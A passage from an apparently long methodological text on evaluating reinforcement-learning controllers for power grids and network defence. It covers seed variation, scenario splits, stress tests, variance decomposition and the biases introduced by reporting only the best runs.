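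In *HUGO*, Lehna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2024) used the full 118-substation grid and the 52 test weeks of the 2022 competition. They drew 20 environment seeds with a random-number generator to avoid picking favourable ones. A retrained version of the learned agent averaged 37.13 with a standard deviation of 4.49, and the middle half of its scores ranged from 33.48 to 39.84.

Hassouna and colleagues reused these weeks and seeds in 2025 and found that rejected commands explained part of the agent's poor result. When a line was out of service, Grid2Op rejected many switching actions at the substations on either end because the commands also tried to move that line. After the team removed that part of the commands, the agent averaged 39.40 (standard deviation 2.98), and a greedy rule-based agent with the same correction averaged 37.91 (standard deviation 3.89). Welch's test on these published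 figures gives a p-value of about 0.18, so on a larger grid with more than twice as many weeks, this learned agent was again hard to tell apart from a simple search. The team's own best agent, trained by imitation, did significantly better than the greedy one.

Reusing the same weeks and seeds makes results from different papers comparable, but it adds no evidence about other weeks. If researchers keep the designs that do well on these 52 weeks, the designs will gradually become tailored to them.

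### A fixed seed hides variation

In the second CAGE Challenge, a public competition in computer network defence, entrants submitted controllers to protect a simulated company network from an attacker. A perfect defence scored 0, and a defender lost points when the attacker gained access to a machine or when the defender wiped and restored one. The organisers tested every entry with the same seed.

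*Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) describes six entries, all based on PPO, and the effect of varying the seed. The seed affects which techniques the attacker uses, and these in turn affect how well each decoy (a fake service that distracts the attacker) works. Under the organisers' fixed seed, the 95% confidence intervals for the six entries ranged from ±0.59 to ±1.63 points. When the seed varied, the results of most entries overlapped widely.

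The size of the effect is hard to judge because the figures for varied seeds are standard deviations and quartiles of the results, while those for the fixed seed are confidence intervals for a mean. Wolk and colleagues found the same spread with 5,000 trials as with 1,000, as expected of a standard deviation, whereas a confidence interval would have shrunk by more than half. Still, a confidence interval from one seed omits the variation between seeds, so it is too narrow for attacks in general.

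A fixed seed is more defensible for ranking entrants, since they all get the same luck. Wolk and colleagues observed informally that the order of their models stayed much the same from seed to seed, which suggests that a hard seed lowers all the scores together. But small gaps are still doubtful. The entries in third, fourth and fifth place scored −57.05, −57.29 and −57.46, closer together than the half-width of the narrowest interval Wolk and colleagues reported.

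Changing the seed does not change the computer network or the attacker's strategy. Wolk and colleagues also tested their defenders on three altered computer networks without retraining the defenders. The table shows total scores for three of the six defenders. The "voting ensemble", which took second place in the competition, combines 37 neural networks. The other two defenders are single neural networks, one of which was trained against a sequence of different attackers.

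| Defender | Original network | User machines swapped | Servers swapped | Extra attack routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting ensemble | −57.1 | −166.2 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| Trained in sequence | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| Tuned PPO | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |

On the original network, the ensemble was the best of the six. With four user machines swapped, it did far worse than the tuned PPO network. With only two servers swapped, it did worse than the defender trained in sequence. Wolk and colleagues consider the extra attack routes the most realistic change, because a company usually knows which machines it has but may not know every path between them. With these routes added, the ensemble still led, but by a much smaller margin.

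Another test used an attacker that wastes turns by breaking into machines it already controls. Simple non-learning defenders did better against this clumsier attacker, as one would expect. Five of the six learned defenders did worse, probably because they had never seen an attacker return to a machine it had lost. Running more seeds with the original attackers would not have exposed this weakness.

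### Dividing scenarios between training, selection and testing

Developers need separate scenarios for training a controller, for choosing among trained versions (validation), and for the final test. A random split can make one of these sets harder than another, so Manczak and colleagues balanced theirs by difficulty. They used the number of actions the greedy agent took in each scenario as a rough measure of difficulty, and sorted the 1,000 scenarios by this measure into ten buckets of 100. They then assigned 70 scenarios from each bucket to training, 10 to validation and 20 to the final test.

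The final test set therefore contains exactly 20 scenarios from the hardest bucket. A random selection of 200 would also contain 20 on average, but the number could easily range from 13 to 27. This variation matters more in smaller sets, where two or three hard weeks can shift the average score by several points.

The method depends on measuring difficulty accurately. If the greedy agent fails on the first day, it has little time to act, so a very hard scenario might look easy. A scenario that is hard for a greedy search may be easy for a controller that plans ahead. Balancing makes the three sets similar to one another, but they may still differ from next year's conditions.

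Park and colleagues generate their price days from seeds, so they can use separate bands of seeds for training, for choosing among checkpoints (saved versions of a controller from different points in training), and for the final test. No price day appears in more than one band. Checkpoint selection uses 120 days and the final test uses 48.

The team explains the figure of 120 days with a standard-error calculation. A single controller's daily net revenue has a standard deviation of \$4,659 across days. Its average over 30 days has a standard error of $4{,}659/\sqrt{30}$, or \$851, which is larger than most of the effects the team wanted to measure. Averaging over 120 days halves the standard error to \$425. With too few days, a developer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest average tends to pick one that scored well by chance.

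By the same formula, the average over the 48 final test days has a standard error of about \$670. Park and colleagues reduce the effect of this uncertainty by comparing controllers on identical days. They also warn against treating the 48 days as 48 independent tests of a design change, since the same three trained agents produced the results on all of them. In their main comparison, controllers with the plant's physical limits built into their choices earned \$3,313 a day more than controllers that were only penalised for violating those limits, with three agents trained for each design.

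Separate seed bands keep test days out of training, but all the days come from one price model. In this model, the random gap between the real-time and day-ahead prices restarts from zero every hour. Park and colleagues note that this removes patterns a real-time controller might exploit, and that the measured benefit of their real-time layer is therefore small. The controller could perform better or worse in a real market in ways that results from the three bands cannot show.

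### Severe conditions that random sampling misses

If a certain kind of storm affects one week in 100, an evaluation set of 24 randomly chosen weeks has a 79% chance of containing no such week, since $0.99^{24} \approx 0.79$. With 52 weeks the chance is still 59%, and a tester would need about 300 weeks to be 95% sure of including at least one. If a 52-week set contains one storm week, that week gets almost twice the weight its frequency justifies. A one-in-1,000 week would get about 19 times the weight. Whether or not the set includes a storm week, the average score is a poor guide to how the controller handles storms.

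Stress tests deal with this by deliberately creating severe conditions. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos tampered with the measurements reaching a learned grid controller but left the simulated grid unchanged. The controller was a ready-made agent of the type Lehna and colleagues studied in 2023. It ran on a 14-substation grid for 35 episodes of up to four weeks.

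The team disturbed the measurements in three ways. The first imitated faulty sensors at random. At each step, there was a set chance that one reading would drop to zero or pick up an error, and the fault lasted half an hour on average. The second method changed readings by up to 10% at every step, in whichever direction made the controller's preferred action look less attractive. The third used a program, also trained by reinforcement learning, to find the moments and readings at which tampering would do the most damage.

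The controller's total reward and survival time mostly stayed above 90% of normal under the random disturbances and the constant small changes, but both fell below 30% under the learned attack. The learned attack changed about 53 of the controller's decisions per 1,000 steps, compared with 34 for the most frequent random disturbances, so its timing and choice of targets probably mattered as well as the number of changes. Testing with random errors alone would not have revealed this serious weakness.

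An estimate of ordinary performance has to weight each of these results by how often its condition occurs. Suppose the controller reaches 100% of its normal performance when undisturbed, 90% with sensor errors and 30% under a learned attack. The plain average is 73%, which is the expected performance only if each condition holds a third of the time. If the grid were undisturbed 98% of the time, with sensor errors for 1.9% and attacks for 0.1%, the average would be 99.7%. A deliberate attack also has no natural frequency, because it happens when someone decides to carry it out. Tjhay and colleagues sensibly report each condition separately.

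For storms and equipment faults, whose frequency engineers can estimate, weighted sampling combines the advantages of stress tests and random tests. The tester draws severe scenarios more often than they occur and then corrects for this in the average. If scenario $s$ occurs with probability $p(s)$ in operation and the tester draws it with probability $q(s)$, the estimate from $n$ scenarios is

$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\, J(c, s_i).$$

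Suppose a controller fails in 40% of storm weeks and 0.1% of other weeks, and storm weeks again make up 1% of the total. Its true failure rate is about 0.5%. A tester who samples 100 weeks at random has a 37% chance of seeing no storm at all. A tester who uses 50 storm weeks and 50 others can expect about 20 failures, enough to show clearly that storms are the problem. The raw failure rate in this second test would be about 20%, 40 times too high. Giving each storm week a weight of 0.02 and each other week a weight of 1.98 brings the expected result back to 0.5%. The standard error of this reweighted estimate is about 0.45 percentage points, compared with about 0.7 for the random sample.

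The correction depends on knowing how common storms are. If they make up 3% of weeks instead of 1%, the failure rate is 1.3%. Reweighting also can't account for conditions the tester never samples, such as the altered networks Wolk and colleagues had to build specially.

Many standard grid tests resemble stress tests. Under the outage rules of Manczak and colleagues, a four-week scenario contains 56 outages spread over five lines, or about 11 per line, which is far more than real transmission lines experience. The test compares controllers under frequent outages, but to estimate how often a real grid would fail, researchers would need to reweight the results with real outage rates.

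## Separating training, scenario and action randomness

A tester has to vary training, scenarios and the controller's random actions separately to find out how much each contributes to the variation in scores. One way is to train $R$ controllers with the same algorithm, test them all on the same $S$ scenarios, and repeat every test $K$ times, changing only the seed for the controller's actions.

### A model of one score

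The score of the controller from run $r$ on scenario $s$ in repeat $k$ is then

$$y_{rsk} = \mu + a_r + b_s + d_{rs} + e_{rsk}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the algorithm's average over every controller it might produce and every scenario they might face. The run effect $a_r$ is the difference between $\mu$ and the average of the controller from run $r$ across all scenarios, and is positive when that controller is better than average. The scenario effect $b_s$ is negative for a scenario that is hard for controllers in general, such as a February week with a damaged line. The interaction $d_{rs}$ covers a controller's strengths and weaknesses on particular scenarios. For example, one controller may handle an outage that most others cannot. The repeat noise $e_{rsk}$ is the difference between the result of a single pass and that controller's average on that scenario.

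Each effect has mean zero and its own variance: $V_{\text{run}}$, $V_{\text{scenario}}$, $V_{\text{interaction}}$ and $V_{\text{repeat}}$. The model comes from generalizability theory, a set of methods that researchers have long used for test scores and ratings, where a mark may depend on the candidate, the questions and the examiner. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) applies the model to reinforcement learning.

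If a controller always takes its most probable action and the scenario's seed fixes every outside event, all $K$ repeats give the same score, so there is no repeat noise. If the simulator draws random numbers that the tester does not control, they add to the repeat noise.

### The variance of an average

Suppose the tester averages all $R \times S \times K$ scores. The average contains only $R$ different run effects, however many episodes each controller plays, so they contribute $V_{\text{run}}/R$ to its variance. It contains $S$ different scenario effects, because every controller faces the same scenarios. There are $RS$ interactions, one for each pairing of a controller with a scenario, and $RSK$ separate draws of repeat noise. If the effects are independent of one another, their variances add:

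$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{V_{\text{run}}}{R} + \frac{V_{\text{scenario}}}{S} + \frac{V_{\text{interaction}}}{RS} + \frac{V_{\text{repeat}}}{RSK}.$$

The square root is the standard error of the average. The formula holds for any distribution of scores, including the two-peaked ones that Tanaka and Mahmood found. The usual 95% interval, about two standard errors either side of the average, also requires the average to be roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful for five runs of an algorithm that fails outright 30% of the time.

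In an invented example with one pass per scenario ($K = 1$), the standard deviations are 8 points between runs, 6 between scenarios, 4 for the interaction and 10 for repeat noise, so the variances are 64, 36, 16 and 100. The table shows how unequally these terms contribute to the variance of the average.

| Runs | Scenarios | Run | Scenario | Interaction | Repeat | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
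| 5 | 50 | 12.80 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 500 | 12.80 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 50 | 6.40 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 2.7 |

Repeat noise is the largest source of variation in a single episode, but it almost entirely averages out over many episodes. Using ten times as many scenarios lowers the standard error only from 3.7 to 3.6, and no number of scenarios would lower it much further. Doubling the number of training runs lowers it to 2.7.

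The 250 episodes in the top row aren't independent, because all 50 episodes of one controller share its run effect. Treating them as independent is a common mistake. The total variance of one episode is 216, so the standard error would come out as $\sqrt{216/250}$, or 0.9, which is a quarter of the correct figure.

### Which terms belong to which claim

The full formula applies to claims about an algorithm's average over scenarios in general. Narrower claims need fewer terms. When a utility has already chosen a controller, the run effect is part of what it wants to measure rather than error. When results concern one fixed evaluation set, the scenario term drops out for the same reason. The standard errors below use the invented example with 50 scenarios and, for claims about the algorithm, five runs.

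| Claim | Variance of the estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, all scenarios | $V_{\text{run}}/R + V_{\text{scenario}}/S + V_{\text{interaction}}/(RS) + V_{\text{repeat}}/(RSK)$ | 3.7 |
| Algorithm, these scenarios only | $V_{\text{run}}/R + V_{\text{interaction}}/(RS) + V_{\text{repeat}}/(RSK)$ | 3.6 |
| One controller, all scenarios | $(V_{\text{scenario}} + V_{\text{interaction}})/S + V_{\text{repeat}}/(SK)$ | 1.7 |
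| One controller, these scenarios only | $V_{\text{repeat}}/(SK)$ | 1.4 |

The interaction stays in the third row because a controller's particular weaknesses affect its score on whichever scenarios the tester draws. Adding scenarios also reduces the standard error much more for one controller than it did for the algorithm. Going from 50 scenarios to 500 lowers it from 1.7 to 0.55 for one controller.

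If the utility trained a sixth controller, its true average would typically differ from the average of the first five by about 9 points, because the prediction error has variance $64 + 14$. None of the figures above measures this difference.

*Learned Bow Control on a Measured Bowed-String Model* (2026) gives a real example of how much an interval can depend on the claim it supports. Its controller, trained five times and tested each time on the same ten randomised starts, kept a simulated string vibrating properly 77.5% of the time on average, with a 95% interval of ±1.6 points. That interval was calculated from the spread of the five run averages, which had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so it applies to new training runs on these ten starts. The averages for the ten starts had a standard deviation of 19.4 points, so an interval for new starts would be about ±14 points. Most of the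 variation here comes from the starting conditions rather than from training luck, as it did in the invented example, so no fixed rule about runs and scenarios can suit every system.

When two controllers face the same scenarios, the scenario effects cancel in the difference between their scores, but the interactions remain. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to leaderboards for language-model agents and notes that this cancellation requires every competitor to face the same conditions, weighted the same way. If one controller is not tested on a few hard weeks, part of the scenario effect stays in the difference.

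### Estimating the four variances

Testers can estimate the variances from the scores themselves, working from the repeats upwards. The variance among repeats of one controller on one scenario, averaged over all the pairings, estimates $V_{\text{repeat}}$. The next step is to average the repeats and remove each controller's and each scenario's overall level. The variance that remains estimates $V_{\text{interaction}} + V_{\text{repeat}}/K$. The controllers' overall averages vary too, with an expected variance of

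$$V_{\text{run}} + \frac{V_{\text{interaction}}}{S} + \frac{V_{\text{repeat}}}{SK},$$

so subtracting the last two terms gives an estimate of $V_{\text{run}}$. The scenario variance follows in the same way from the scenario averages. A subtraction sometimes gives a negative number, which researchers usually report as zero.

With only one pass per scenario, testers can't tell the interaction from repeat noise. They can still calculate the standard error, because with $K = 1$ both terms have the same divisor and the standard error depends only on their sum.

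Reveron-Fonseca made these estimates in a small grid world where an agent had 32 steps to find a red ball and could see only the squares in front of it. Each of two types of network was trained 30 times. Each final controller played 64 test maps, which correspond to scenarios here, four times with different action seeds. The network without memory found the ball in about 59% of episodes. Its estimated standard deviations for a single episode were about 6 percentage points between runs, 30 between maps, 14 for the interaction and 36 for repeat noise.

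The average over 30 runs with one pass per map then has a standard error of 1.4 points for claims about those 64 maps and 4.0 points for claims about new ones. For new maps, variation between maps alone gives an interval of more than ±7 points. Narrowing it to ±5 would take about 140 maps, even with unlimited training runs.

The estimates also depend on what the tester measures. Reveron-Fonseca gave each run a yes-or-no verdict on whether it had learned the task, based on its success rate in two consecutive checks during training. Repeat noise accounted for 76% of the variance of this verdict between runs of the network with memory. Replaying the same saved controllers with new action seeds reversed the verdict for eight of the 30 runs. Near the threshold, a small difference in score can reverse a yes-or-no verdict.

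Repeating evaluations therefore helps much more with estimating the share of runs that learn the task than with estimating the success rate. Detecting a 10-point gap between the two networks in the share of runs that learn would take 93 runs of each network with one evaluation per run, or 46 with three. Detecting a 10-point gap in final success would take 11 runs of each with one evaluation, or 9 with three. These figures come from one simple task with very small networks, so an infrastructure team would need its own pilot study to get usable figures.

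### A simpler version with two parts

Bjorck and colleagues used a shorter formula in their work on simulated robots. They assumed that each run plays its own independent set of episodes, and split an episode's distance from the overall average into its distance from the run's average and the run's distance from the overall average. For any given run, the first distance averages zero, so the two are uncorrelated and

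$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{V_{\text{algorithm}}}{R} + \frac{V_{\text{sample}}}{RS}.$$

The algorithm variance is the same as $V_{\text{run}}$. The sample variance combines the other three variances, since an episode can differ from its run's average due to the starting conditions, the controller's response to them, or chance within the episode.

They estimated both from ten runs and ten episodes on each of their five difficult tasks. The standard errors in the table are calculated from those estimates.

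| Task | Algorithm variance | Sample variance | 10 runs, 10 episodes | 10 runs, 100 episodes | 20 runs, 10 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 80,003 | 1,922 | 89.6 | 89.5 | 63.3 |
| Hopping | 9,774 | 451 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 22.2 |
| Turning an object | 55,216 | 143,763 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 59.0 |
| Swinging up a two-part arm | 5,711 | 11,183 | 26.1 | 24.1 | 18.5 |
| Reaching a target | 35,232 | 176,212 | 72.7 | 60.8 | 51.4 |

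On three of the tasks, results vary more between episodes of the same controller than between controllers. Even so, increasing the number of episodes per run from ten to 100 reduces the standard error by at most 16%, on the reaching task, while doubling the number of runs reduces it by 29% on every task. Bjorck and colleagues concluded that their usual ten episodes were enough. Adding episodes helps more when a tester starts with fewer, however. On the reaching task, the standard error would be 145 with one episode per run and half that with ten.

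The shorter formula is wrong when every run faces the same scenarios, which is normal in grid and network-defence benchmarks. It divides the scenario variance by $RS$, but a shared set contains only $S$ different scenarios. In the grid world, the shorter formula would give 1.5 points for new maps instead of 4.0. The 1.5 would be correct if each of the 30 runs had played its own 64 maps, or 1,920 in all. Separate scenarios therefore estimate an algorithm's general level better, but shared scenarios make controllers easier to compare.

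### Re-testing one network defender

*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from a setting close to infrastructure. CAGE Challenge 4 is a later edition of the network-defence competition that Wolk and colleagues studied. Five agents defend a simulated company network and lose points when an attacker disrupts it or its users cannot work. Scores are negative, and agents that do nothing score about −6,593 per episode.

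The team tested KEEP, a defender that its developers trained with PPO and released for others to run. KEEP finished fifth of 14 in the competition, with a score of −193.68. It draws its actions at random from learned probabilities, and the official evaluation script fixes the environment's seed but not the seed for those draws. The team ran the same two-episode test twice with identical commands and got scores of −196.5 and −181.

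Rice and colleagues tested the same released version of KEEP four times on the same 100 environment seeds, using different action seeds each time. The four averages were −187.32, −196.09, −198.44 and −183.51. Their mean is −191.34, with a 95% interval from −202.61 to −180.07 that contains the published score. The best and worst averages are 14.9 points apart, although the controller and the scenarios were the same. In one pair of these tests, KEEP scored higher in one test than in the other in 66 of the 100 episodes, a difference that would be significant under an ordinary sign test.

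With a single controller, the scenario effect and the interaction merge, so the team split the variance of an episode's score into two parts. The standard deviation was 59.39 points between repeats of the same scenario and 21.03 between scenarios. Action sampling therefore accounted for

$$\frac{59.39^2}{59.39^2 + 21.03^2} \approx 88.9\%$$

of the variance, with a 95% interval from 71.6% to 99.8%. When the team repeated both seeds, the scores matched exactly, so the variation starts with the controller's random choices. A different choice early in an episode changes what the attacker and the users do next, and the two episodes drift apart. A second released defender, H-MARL Expert, had a similar share of 83.1% over six repeats.

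KEEP's average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The competition's top two entries scored −113.81 and −118.46, a gap of 4.65. The leaderboard gives only a mean for each entry, and the organisers' paper adds an unlabelled ± figure over 100 episodes for the best agent from each of the top four teams. If the top entries vary as much as KEEP, two equally good defenders would score at least 4.65 points apart about 60% of the time. The test is precise enough to separate KEEP from H-MARL Expert, which scored about 51 points better on the same scenarios.

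A few scenarios strongly influence the 88.9% share attributed to action sampling. The standard deviation between repeats was 36.5 points in the median scenario but 335.4 in the most variable one, which is what four repeats would give if three scored the same and the fourth scored 671 points worse. Because variance uses squared differences, that one scenario accounts for almost a third of the total action-sampling variance, while a scenario at the median accounts for less than half a percent. Without the five most variable scenarios, the action-sampling share falls to 72.0%. The confidence interval is wide partly because it comes from resampling the 100 scenarios, and each resample may include several of the extreme ones or none.

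At 72.0%, action sampling is still the largest source of variation, so the finding doesn't depend on those five scenarios. It wouldn't be sensible to discard them as outliers when judging reliability, because a company would want to know that its defender occasionally scores several hundred points lower in the same situation.

The same figures can guide how to divide a fixed number of test episodes between scenarios and repeats. Running 100 scenarios four times each gives a standard error of 3.6 points for KEEP's average over scenarios in general, while running 400 scenarios once each gives about 3.2, because repeats reduce only the action-sampling part of the variance. Repeats are still needed to measure how large each part is.

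Testers also need to check that their scenarios differ. Rice and colleagues found that KEEP's copy of the evaluation script reuses starting conditions when it runs episodes in parallel. With 12 parallel processes, 100 episodes cover at most 12 scenarios, which would raise the standard error from 6.3 to about 8.5 points. If the user also sets a seed, all 100 episodes replay one scenario, and the standard error is about 22 points. The team knows of no published score that came from this faulty mode.

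### Random and greedy action choice

KEEP performed much worse when it always took the most probable action (greedy choice) than when it sampled its actions. On the same 100 environment seeds, it averaged −552.22 with greedy choice and −187.32 with sampling. Greedy choice removed the variation between repeated runs of the same scenario, but it made the score depend much more on the scenario. The standard deviation across episodes therefore rose from 61.24 to 343.75 points, and the standard error of a 100-episode average rose from about 6 points to 34.

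*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) reports similar differences for PPO controllers in video games. In a mining game, the controllers averaged 5.93 points on new levels when they sampled actions from their policies and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action (greedy choice). Pressing buttons completely at random scored 1.17. In another game, greedy choice scored higher than sampling, with 25.79 points against 22.89.

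Keshari suggests that a greedy controller can get stuck when its network has only a slight preference between actions. It makes the same poor choice every time it returns to the same situation, whereas a random controller eventually tries something else. Keshari did not test this directly, but did test another explanation, that a network may split its preference for one move among several buttons with the same effect. Combining those buttons did not fix the problem with greedy play. Rice and colleagues did not investigate the cause in KEEP. A team deploying a controller in greedy mode has to test it in that mode, because its score under random choice could be much better or worse.

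### Retraining the same defender

All the KEEP results so far come from one released set of weights. The 88.9% is a share of the variance with the controller fixed, so it excludes variation between training runs. To measure that variation, Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP from scratch with three training seeds and tested each resulting controller four times on the same 100 environment seeds.

| Controller | Mean of four tests | 95% interval over action seeds |
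|---|---|---|
| Released version | −191.34 | −202.61 to −180.07 |
| Retrained, run 1 | −316.72 | −339.08 to −294.35 |
| Retrained, run 2 | −218.71 | −234.04 to −203.38 |
| Retrained, run 3 | −189.97 | −192.39 to −187.56 |

The retrained controllers' scores differ by up to 126.7 points, while the interval for the released version is only 22.5 points wide. Testing the released version a thousand more times would narrow that interval but wouldn't measure the spread between training runs. An earlier retraining by another group scored −202.34, which is inside the released version's interval, so a reader couldn't tell from the score alone whether the group had trained a new controller or re-tested the released one.

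The three averages have a standard deviation of about 66 points. If that is typical, and if retrained controllers vary between episodes as much as the released one, action sampling accounts for only about 40% of the variance when both the training run and the episode are new. Its share is even smaller in the average of a 100-episode test, where testing contributes less than 1% of the variance and differences between training runs contribute nearly all the rest.

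However, three runs are far too few to measure this spread well. Assuming a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is about 35 to 420 points. The interval for the algorithm's average is also wide, from about −407 to −77.

Some of the spread may also come from differences in learning speed. Training stopped after 2,000 updates because the budget ran out, while runs 1 and 3 were still improving. Run 3 had the worst score of the three after 800 updates and the best at the end, so more training could change the order again.

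The retrained controllers also differ from the original in how they were trained. The released training program effectively used one network layout throughout, and Rice and colleagues repaired it to supply new layouts at every update. One additional run with the single layout and run 1's seed finished 70 points lower than run 1. KEEP's developers did not record how long they trained the released version or how they selected it, so it could be a typical result or the best of many. All these measurements come from one simulator and its standard attacker, and the shares of variance due to training, scenarios and actions could be quite different for a grid or water controller.

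## How chance and selection produce misleading rankings

A ranking of controllers can be wrong because of chance in training or testing, because someone chose which results to report after seeing them, or because one side of the comparison had an advantage.

### Too few training runs

Suppose two algorithms have true average scores 4 points apart, and each has a standard deviation of 8 points between training runs, as in the earlier invented example. If a researcher trains five controllers with each algorithm and tests them thoroughly, the difference between the two measured averages has a standard error of $8\sqrt{2/5}$, or 5.1 points. If scores are normally distributed, the worse algorithm comes out ahead 21% of the time. That figure is 27% with three runs of each algorithm and 6% with 20.

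A significance test would stop the researcher from announcing most of these wrong results, but it would also exaggerate the advantage in the correct ones. With five runs of each algorithm, a difference must typically reach about 11.7 points to be significant at the 5% level, so anyone who publishes only significant differences will tend to report this 4-point advantage as roughly three times its real size or more.

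In the best-known demonstration, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*) trained ten controllers to make a simulated "cheetah" run. They used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO, and changed only the random seed between runs. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves. The two averages looked like results from different algorithms, and a t-test, averaged over all of training, gave $t = -9.09$ and $p = 0.0016$.

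This proves that such a split can happen, but it doesn't show how often. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and about six of them would look significant at the 5% level by chance. The published figures can't come from a single ordinary $t$-test, because a $t$ of −9.09 with five runs on each side would give a $p$ of about 0.00002.

In 2021, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues examined the problem on a larger scale in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, using Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games in which a controller learns from only two to three hours of play. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs per game. The team ran each of five published algorithms 100 times on each game, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from each hundred to see what a typical paper might have reported.

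The usual summary on this benchmark, the median score across games, varied a lot between sets of runs. The algorithm DER was probably better than OTR, although the published scores ranked OTR higher. The team also compared two separate sets of runs of the same algorithm, SPR, and found that the medians could differ by 20% even with 100 runs in each set. When they artificially raised the scores in one set by 25%, they needed 25 runs per set to detect the improvement reliably. For a 10% rise, they needed 100.

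On Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games, several newer algorithms presented as improvements had only an estimated 50–70% chance of beating an older one when a single run of each was compared on a randomly chosen game. For one, the estimate was 40–50%. Because these figures describe single pairs of runs, 60% is compatible with a real but modest gain in the average, but a figure below 50% is harder to reconcile with the claimed improvement.

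Small samples can also hide real differences. SPR's advantage over DER was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs but became significant with more. Agarwal and colleagues therefore warn against reading "not significant" as "no improvement". The algorithms in both studies are now old, but the run-to-run variation that Tanaka and Mahmood measured in 2026 is large enough to cause the same errors.

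### Reporting the best run

Some researchers train several controllers and publish only the best. Henderson and colleagues listed the number of runs behind the results in seven well-known papers, and two of those papers included only their best two, three or five runs.

If scores are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $N$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(y_1,\dots,y_N)] = \mu + c_N\,\sigma, \qquad c_N = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx,$$

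where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The last column of the table assumes a standard deviation of 8 points between runs.

| Runs trained | $c_N$ | Best run's expected lead over the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.5 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 6.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 9.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12.3 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 14.9 points |

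If one algorithm is scored by the best of five training runs and an identical one by its average, the first would appear 9.3 points better. Comparing best runs is also unfair if one team trained ten controllers and the other five, because the best of ten would score 3 points higher than the best of five.

Real scores are often not normally distributed, and the best run can then be even more misleading. On the pendulum task, 30% of PPO's runs fail. A set of five runs still contains at least one success 99.8% of the time, so the best of five would look almost the same if PPO never failed.

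Agarwal and colleagues argue that a researcher who reports the best of $N$ training runs is studying the algorithm "train $N$ and keep the best", and has only one result from it. This is their reply to the argument that the best run should be reported because a company would train several controllers and install the best one. To learn what the best of ten usually achieves, a researcher would have to repeat the whole procedure, for example by training 50 controllers to get five results.

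The winner's score is also a little too high. Suppose a company tests five controllers on ten shared scenarios, with the interaction variance of 16 and repeat variance of 100 from the earlier example. The best controller will score about 10.1 points above the algorithm's average. Roughly 8.6 of those points reflect a better controller, and the rest is luck that will not carry over to new scenarios.

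When candidates perform almost equally well, the leader's margin is almost entirely luck. KEEP's average score over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so running the test five times and keeping the best result would raise its score by about 7.3 points on average. That is more than the gap between the top two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard.

### Why the highest score favours erratic controllers

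Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained three algorithms with ten seeds each on five Atari games and tested each trained controller on 100 games. Many controllers scored very differently from one game to the next. On Breakout, controllers trained with the PPO algorithm covered nearly the full range of scores possible in the first level. On Q*bert, the scores of controllers trained with another algorithm, A2C, formed two separate clusters. Their average of 2,425 fell between the clusters, at a score the controllers rarely got.

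Choosing the controller with the highest single score therefore favors erratic controllers. For example, a steady controller might average 60 with a standard deviation of 5, and an erratic one 50 with a standard deviation of 20. If each runs for ten episodes, the steady controller's best score averages 67.7 and the erratic one's averages 80.8, so this method usually picks the erratic controller. But the erratic controller's worst score averages 19.2, compared with 52.3 for the steady one, and a grid operator would care far more about the worst score. Choosing by the average of the ten episodes would pick the erratic controller only about 6% of the time.

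Using the average reduces the bias but does not remove it. Clary and colleagues explain that the top average is more likely to belong to a lucky candidate when there are more candidates, fewer or shorter test episodes, or more variable scores. They did not count how often real selections picked the wrong candidate. Their suggested remedies include collecting new scores for the winner, which takes little extra work because it needs no further training.

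### Choosing on the scenarios that supply the score

Selection also happens within a single training run. Performance can rise, collapse and recover, so someone has to choose which checkpoint counts as the result. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) describes three common rules: keep the last version, the one with the best recent training episodes, or the one that does best on separate validation episodes. Software libraries often apply one of these rules by default, and researchers may not check which.

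Echevarrieta and colleagues trained PPO with 30 seeds on each of seven simulated control tasks. They estimated the performance of every version of the controller from 500 starting states not used for validation. Common selection rules could return a controller considerably worse than the best one training had produced. Selecting by performance in recent training episodes has another flaw, because those episodes may come from several successive versions of the controller and so do not measure any one of them. The team recommends validating on separate episodes and limiting the computing time this uses.

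The opposite error is to report the winning validation score as the final result. If $N$ checkpoints are equally good and all face the same $S$ scenarios $K$ times each, the scenario effects are the same for all of them, but the winner's score will still be too high by about

$$c_N\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{interaction}}}{S} + \frac{V_{\text{repeat}}}{SK}}.$$

With the earlier variances and one pass per scenario, choosing the best of ten checkpoints inflates the winner's score by 2.3 points on 50 scenarios and by 5.2 points on ten scenarios. Running the winner again on the same scenarios removes only the inflation from repeat noise. The inflation from the interaction between checkpoint and scenario remains, because the winner may happen to suit those weeks, and only testing on held-out scenarios can reveal this. L2RPN's hidden test scenarios prevent much of this selection.

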